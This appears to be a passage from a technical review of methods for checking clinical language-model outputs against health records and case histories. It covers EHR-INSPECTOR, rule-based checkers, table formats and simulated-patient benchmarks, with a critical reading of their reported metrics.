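The accompanying system, EHR-INSPECTOR, can use more than one query to check a claim. It gives a language model eight tools for searching table entries by spelling or meaning, showing an entry's typical values, and fetching the rows for a given period or range of values. It does not check claims about past history or future plans, because the tables mostly cover the current stay.

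The table shows the share of annotated items that each system found and labelled correctly, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column gives the share of items that the annotators labelled consistent.

| Type of note | CheckEHR | EHR-INSPECTOR | Consistent items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 48.8% | 77.4% | 58.4% |
| Physicians' notes | 28.1% | 79.6% | 84.1% |
| Nursing notes | 38.1% | 72.5% | 83.2% |

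EHR-INSPECTOR is much better than CheckEHR on these harder statements. But a checker that found every item and labeled them all consistent would score roughly the percentages in the last column, which are higher than EHR-INSPECTOR's scores for two of the three types of note. This comparison is harsh because EHR-INSPECTOR loses points for items it fails to find, but its scores still don't show how many inconsistencies it catches.

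The scores also come from a lenient grader, another language model that accepted clinically plausible alternatives to the annotators' answers. Strict grading lowered them by six to eight points. The choice of model made a larger difference, with lenient scores of 55% to 60% with Qwen3 32B and 28% to 30% with GPT-OSS 20B.

All four models tested most often erred by stopping their search too early. This is especially risky for a claim such as "no fever during the stay", because one normal temperature is consistent with the claim but can't prove it.

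### Rules instead of a language model

A checker can reach a verdict without a language model. The one in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* turns each statement in the summary into four fields: an entity, an attribute, a value and a time (for example, metformin, dose, 500 mg twice daily and 10 May). It does the same with the record, then uses a small text-comparison model to pair each summary statement with the most similar one from the record.

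The program then applies fixed rules to find conflicts in negation, numbers and units, and the order of events. It also rejects impossible combinations, such as a patient being on a breathing tube and breathing unaided at the same time, and flags missing treatments, as when a summary mentions pneumonia but not the antibiotics in the record. The program extracts the fields from sentences and does not query the hospital's tables, although the fields resemble a table row.

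On 3,786 statements, the checker's F1 score was 0.856. The published rates imply the following counts.

| | Checker passed | Checker flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Supported statements | 2,340 | 502 |
| Unsupported statements | 288 | 656 |

The false-support rate is therefore 31%, and 43% of the flags are false alarms. The F1 score makes the checker look better than this because it measures success at recognising supported statements, which make up three quarters of the test. A program that passed every statement would have an F1 score of 0.858.

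The researchers also removed the rules one at a time to measure their importance. F1 fell most without the number rule, to 0.696, and least without the time rule, to 0.780. These results are hard to reconcile with the design, because a statement has to satisfy every rule. Removing one should let more supported statements pass, but fewer passed in each test. The paper also reports slightly higher accuracy than DOSSIER (79.1% against 78.6%), but the two systems checked different claims.

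The main advantage of fixed rules is that they give the same result every time and can identify the conflict, such as a wrong number. But they only catch errors that the people who wrote them anticipated. For example, "She takes metformin 500 mg twice daily" matches the drug, number and unit in the invented patient's record. The time rule doesn't apply, because it compares the order of two events and this claim has only one. The negation rule looks for words such as "no", "not" and "denies", so it might not recognise "stopped", and the claim could pass.

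### Writing a table out for a model

A language model can also check the claim against the rows given as text, but their format can affect the answer. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, 2026) tested this with the prescriptions of 200 synthetic patients, stored in FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records. Five models had to list each patient's current drugs from four versions of the same data, including raw JSON, a format with nested labels and values. The table shows the F1 scores of three of the models, where 1 means a perfect list.

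| Model | Raw JSON | Table | Sentences | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

Mistral scored 19 points higher with sentences than with JSON. However, the version in sentences also listed the current drugs first, under a heading that identified them as current, so part of the task was already done. Pator recommends JSON for the largest model, but JSON's advantage over sentences is very small for that model. Its lists from sentences were perfect for 197 patients, and the program couldn't read its replies for the other three. The evidence against the timeline is clearer, because the large model scored zero for 25 patients with that format.

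Models more often left out a current drug than invented one, and the smaller models began to miss more drugs once a patient was taking about seven to ten. A verifier with the same weakness would wrongly reject true claims about a patient's drugs, particularly when the patient takes many.

Studies of general tables have found no single best format. In *LTEM* (2026), models answered questions about simple tables almost equally well from HTML, the format of web pages, and from CSV, which separates values with commas (0.812 and 0.808). CSV needed less than half as many tokens for the table. On harder tables, the ranking of formats depended more on the dataset. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) reports that JSON helped models look up single values but hurt them on ordered calculations across several rows. Checking a claim like "Her creatinine rose" involves that second kind of task.

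### Exact queries or flexible reading

Queries are the better choice for doses, dates, counts and trends because they can cover every row and give the same answer each time. They are also the only practical choice for very large tables. In *ClaimDB*, Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026) had 30 models check claims against 80 databases on subjects from schools to crime, with about 4.5 million rows per claim. The best model, GPT-5 mini, was right 83% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 81%.

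Almost all of these two models' queries ran successfully (93% and 99%), so most of their errors probably came from valid queries that looked up the wrong thing, which produce no warning. When the database couldn't settle a claim, GPT-5 mini still gave a definite verdict in 22% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 32%. Many weaker models instead answered "not enough info" far too often. These are small models from 2025, and stronger ones may do better.

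One safeguard is to show how the system reached its verdict. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) reports the exact SQL behind each verdict, and was 94.3% accurate on TabFact, a standard test with small tables. Few doctors read SQL, though, so the matching rows and the time window would be more useful to them. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) describes another safeguard, in which a second model-based component checks the query and its result, then accepts the answer, repairs it or declines to answer.

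Flexible reading is better than an exact word search at matching different descriptions of the same thing. For example, a search for the note's words would miss the match when a note describes a patient as "alert" and the table has an entry for level of consciousness, or when the note reports "no rash" and the table records intact skin.

The two approaches can work together. When Kwon and colleagues removed the tools that help EHR-INSPECTOR find the right table entry, its F1 score rose from 74.8 to 76.0. Removing the tools that fetch rows by time and value lowered the score to 71.3. The test covered only 22 notes, but it suggests that a strong model can match the names itself and benefits more from tools that retrieve exact rows.

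For the invented patient, a model could list the codes for metformin and work out that "takes" refers to 10 May. A program could then run the query, repeat it without the date condition, and show the doctor the prescription that ended on 3 May. But if nobody had entered the end date in the prescription table, the query result would support the claim while the notes contradicted it. The checker should then show the doctor both the table entry and the note.

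## Checking simulated patients against their case histories

Doctors reach many diagnoses by asking questions. To test whether a medical model can do the same, researchers have a second language model play the patient. The simulated patient answers from a written case history that the model under test, the doctor model, can't see. In *MEDIQ*, Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) built such a test from medical exam questions. Their doctor model starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and can ask questions before choosing one of several answers. On one of their two question sets, GPT-3.5 was right in 55.8% of cases with the whole history and 45.6% with only the opening details.

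An invented symptom would spoil the test, because the doctor model could reason well and still reach the wrong diagnosis. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the patient takes no medication according to the history, but the simulated patient claims to have started insulin the week before. Revealing too much is also a problem. Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues (2026), in *Doctorina MedBench*, restrict their simulated patient to facts in the case record, partly so that it doesn't give away the whole solution.

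The atomic-fact method can detect invented symptoms. The patient's reply is the response, and the case history is the source.

### Three ways to play a patient

Li and colleagues compared three designs, all using GPT-3.5:

- **Direct:** The model receives the history and the question, and answers without further instructions.
- **Instruct:** The model must answer truthfully from the history, without drawing inferences. If the history has no answer, it gives a fixed reply that the patient cannot answer the question.
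- **Fact-Select:** The program first splits the history into a numbered list of atomic facts. The model then answers by choosing at most two facts from the list, or gives the same fixed refusal.

Fact-Select splits the patient's history to produce a reply, whereas Li and colleagues checked each reply by splitting the reply itself and calculating its factual precision. The factuality score averages this precision over all replies about one patient, and then over all patients, much as FActScore averages over biographies.

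A statement counts as supported if it closely matches any fact from the history. For replies in the third person, an embedding model converts the statement and the fact into lists of numbers, and the program accepts the match if the lists' similarity is at least 0.8 out of 1. For replies in the first person, the program uses GPT-4 to check for a match.

The relevance score measures whether a reply answers the question. Li and colleagues turned each fact in a history into a question with that fact as the right answer, then compared the patient's reply with it. They define the score in the main text as the average similarity between the reply and the right answer, but in the appendix as the share of statements in the reply that match the right answer. A score of 80 could therefore mean that replies were on average fairly similar to the right answer, or that four in five statements matched it.

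They also showed annotators pairs of replies to 500 questions and asked which reply was more accurate and complete. The last column shows how often each design won, leaving out ties.

| Design | Factuality | Relevance | Preferred by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55.9 | 75.5 | 36% |
| Instruct | 62.8 | 78.6 | 37% |
| Fact-Select | 89.1 | 79.9 | 64% |

### Why copying scores well

Fact-Select would score high on factuality almost automatically, because its replies are copies of stored facts and the score checks whether each statement resembles a stored fact. Li and colleagues conclude that using atomic facts greatly reduces hallucination, but the result mainly shows that GPT-3.5 usually followed the instruction to copy. The paper doesn't explain why the score is 11 points short of 100. Refusals may account for some of the gap, since "the patient cannot answer this question" matches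 nothing in the history.

Part of the 33-point gap between Direct and Fact-Select reflects wording, so Direct's low score doesn't mean that 44% of its statements were invented. Direct sometimes answered just "Yes", as when it was asked whether the patient had had similar episodes before. The history recorded two in the past five years, so the answer is correct, but it resembles no stored fact and the similarity check would probably reject it. The annotators' preference is better evidence for Fact-Select, although Li and colleagues had told them to mark down bare yes-or-no answers.

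Copying facts from a list is still a sensible way to keep invented symptoms out of a test, but the list can omit facts from the case history. In the paper's sample history, a woman has lost weight "because of her diminished appetite". The sample list of ten facts includes the weight loss but not the poor appetite. If the doctor model asked about her appetite, the closest fact on the list would be that she drinks a glass of wine instead of eating dinner. A score based on the same list would not reveal the omission.

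The relevance results also suggest that choosing the right fact is harder than copying it. Every question in that test could be answered from the history, so a patient that copied only the right fact would score close to 100. Fact-Select scored 79.9, barely above Instruct, so it probably often chose the wrong fact, added a second one or refused to answer.

A later design no longer copies the history exactly. In *The Dialogue That Heals*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) split each history into atomic units and have a model select up to three for each question. A second prompt then turns the selected units into a first-person reply. The researchers state that this improves factuality and relevance, but they don't report a test of either. Since the model writes new sentences, it could again add something that isn't in the history.

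### Asking the invented patient about her family

Suppose the invented patient gets this question from a doctor model: "Does anyone in your family have heart disease?" The only family history in her record is that her mother had breast cancer. The table shows five possible replies.

| Reply | Statements supported | Contradicts the record? | Answers the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| My mother had breast cancer | 1 of 1 | no | no |
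| I can't answer that | no medical facts to check | no | no |
| Nobody in my family has heart disease | 0 of 1 | no | yes |
| My father had a heart attack | 0 of 1 | no | yes |
| Nobody in my family has had heart disease or cancer | 0 of 2 | yes | yes |

Only the first reply has perfect factuality, although it doesn't answer the question. A doctor model might even infer from it that there is no heart disease in the family.

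The refusal is the most faithful reply here. But if the doctor model had asked about cancer, the same refusal would have withheld a fact in her record without making any false statement about her health. Factuality can't detect this, just as factual precision can't detect omissions in a summary. Fact-Select also has to withhold something whenever more than two facts are relevant, because it is limited to two.

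Refusals can also affect the doctor model's result. In Li and colleagues' test, doctor models often repeated questions, especially when the case history didn't contain the answer. Removing either the repeated or the unanswerable questions from the conversation raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about two percentage points. A real patient would usually know whether a parent had heart disease, so some of these refusals happen only because the case histories are short.

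The denial and the invented heart attack both score zero, but the heart attack is more likely to do harm. Exam writers usually include whatever the right answer depends on, so "no heart disease" is a reasonable guess and would rarely mislead the doctor model. A father's heart attack could change the diagnosis.

A similarity check may also accept some unsupported denials. The case history of the woman with poor appetite includes "no significant past medical history". If she said she had no significant family history, the statement might pass because the wording is so close, even though the case history doesn't mention her family.

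Factuality also does not measure whether a reply sounds like a patient. Fact-Select's replies in the published test refer to "the patient" in the third person. A reply can also include facts a patient would not know. If the invented patient answered a question about tiredness with "my creatinine was 1.3 mg/dL on 6 May", the statement would match her laboratory table, but few patients could say it. *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating the atomic facts a patient can report from those a clinician has to discover.

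### Two contradictions in 265 turns

Later researchers have had people check whole conversations. Won, Kook and Jo (2026), in *Think Like a Doctor*, built simulated patients from emergency department records. Each patient has a profile with labelled fields, including the symptoms that the person reported or denied. Three annotators checked all 265 patient replies in 45 conversations against these profiles. They found that two replies (0.75%) contradicted the profile. With so few contradictions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.7%.

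The check was meant to measure the risk of fabricated answers, but its result counts only contradictions. The invented patient's claim about her father's heart attack would not count, because her record doesn't mention her father. The simulator is instructed to say that such information is unknown, but the 0.75% figure doesn't show how often it did.

Physicians who read ten of the conversations noticed other problems. Some patients suddenly mentioned an important symptom late in the conversation, and some suggested their own diagnosis, for example by linking a symptom to an earlier blood clot. Such a remark can make the doctor model's task too easy even if it is consistent with the profile.

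### Physicians' verdicts on 32 conversations

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition of error. Its simulated patients are based on real visits to general practitioners, and each has an assigned personality, language level and memory. Two senior physicians read 32 conversations and judged whether each patient turn was consistent with the record. They were told to mark a turn inconsistent if anything in it was unsupported or contradictory, and consistent if it had no clinical content, such as a greeting. The reported share of consistent turns was 96.9%. The physicians also found 93.8% of turns realistic, and judged that the patient kept to the assigned character in 87.5% of conversations.

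These percentages equal 31, 30 and 28 out of 32, the number of conversations. That may be a coincidence, but the first two could be shares of conversations instead of turns. If 3.1% of turns were inconsistent and each conversation had six patient turns, about 17% of conversations would contain an inconsistency, assuming the errors were independent. If the 3.1% refers to conversations, only about 3% would.

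The physicians' reported agreement, a kappa of 0.98, is not conclusive. Chen and colleagues capped conversations at ten turns, so the physicians judged at most about 320 turns. With so few inconsistent turns, a single disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.95.

### Evidence precision in psychiatric cases

In *MentalHospital*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) returned to scoring individual facts. They chose 20 psychiatric cases and asked each simulated patient 12 prepared questions, which gave 240 replies per design. Some questions were open, some asked for a particular detail, and some contained a false assumption, such as "How long has your father had heart disease?" for the invented patient.

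The simplest design for a simulated patient is a language model with the patient's record in its prompt. The other designs add instructions for an individual manner of speaking, a memory that retrieves only the topic under discussion, or both. Several language models compared the simulated patients' replies with the record to measure coverage and evidence precision (factual precision for clinical facts). Three clinicians rated realism from 1 to 5.

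| Design | Coverage | Evidence precision | Hallucination rate | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record in the prompt | 72.4% | 86.1% | 7.8% | 2.12 |
| With manner of speaking | 72.4% | 85.7% | 9.0% | 4.12 |
| With selective memory | 84.8% | 91.6% | 4.5% | 3.55 |
| With both | 88.9% | 93.3% | 3.1% | 4.17 |

The manner of speaking nearly doubled the realism score but slightly increased hallucination, so a more realistic patient isn't necessarily more faithful to the case history. Selective memory improved both coverage and precision, which suggests that a model answers better when it is given only the relevant part of a long record. Fact-Select relies on a similar idea.

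In the best design, 6.7% of stated facts lacked support, but the hallucination rate was 3.1%, so the two figures must measure different things. The hallucination rate may be a share of replies instead of facts, or it may count only the more serious additions.

### One patient, four error rates

The published figures are hard to compare because they use different units and count different errors.

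| Check | Unit | What counts against the patient | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Fact-Select | statement, averaged by reply | no close match in the history | similarity score or GPT-4 | 89.1% supported |
| Won and colleagues | turn | a contradiction | three annotators | 0.75% contradictory |
| Chen and colleagues | turn, as reported | a contradiction or an unsupported addition | two physicians | 96.9% consistent |
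| Yang and colleagues, best design | clinical fact | no support in the record | several language models | 93.3% supported |

Suppose a simulated patient takes part in 20 conversations with five turns each and states 200 facts in total. Eight facts lack support, and one of those eight contradicts the history. The eight facts occur in six turns, spread over five conversations. All of these descriptions would then be correct:

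- 4% of facts lack support.
- 6% of turns contain an unsupported fact.
- 1% of turns contradict the history.
- 25% of conversations contain an unsupported fact.

Subtracting 0.75% from 100% therefore doesn't show that Won and colleagues' patient is more faithful than Yang and colleagues'. The two patients also faced different questions. Prepared questions with false assumptions are likely to provoke more errors than an ordinary conversation, and greetings raise the share of consistent turns without testing anything.

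Some simulated patients are also designed to make mistakes. Gong and colleagues give their patients vague memories and emotions that can distort what they report. With GPT-4o mini as the doctor model, limiting how much the patient disclosed at once reduced the share of the patient's facts that came out in the conversation from 51% to 44%. Adding colloquial language, vagueness and emotion reduced it to 40%, and the share of correct diagnoses fell from 58% with the basic patient to 51%. A fidelity check has to separate intended lapses from accidental ones, because otherwise a patient that correctly acts out a poor memory would score worse than one that recites the record.

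The most useful figure for comparing doctor models would be the share of conversations in which an unintended error by the simulated patient could have changed the diagnosis, because the doctor model gets one result per conversation. None of the published rates measures this directly. To estimate it, someone with medical knowledge would have to read whole conversations and judge the effect of each invented or withheld fact.
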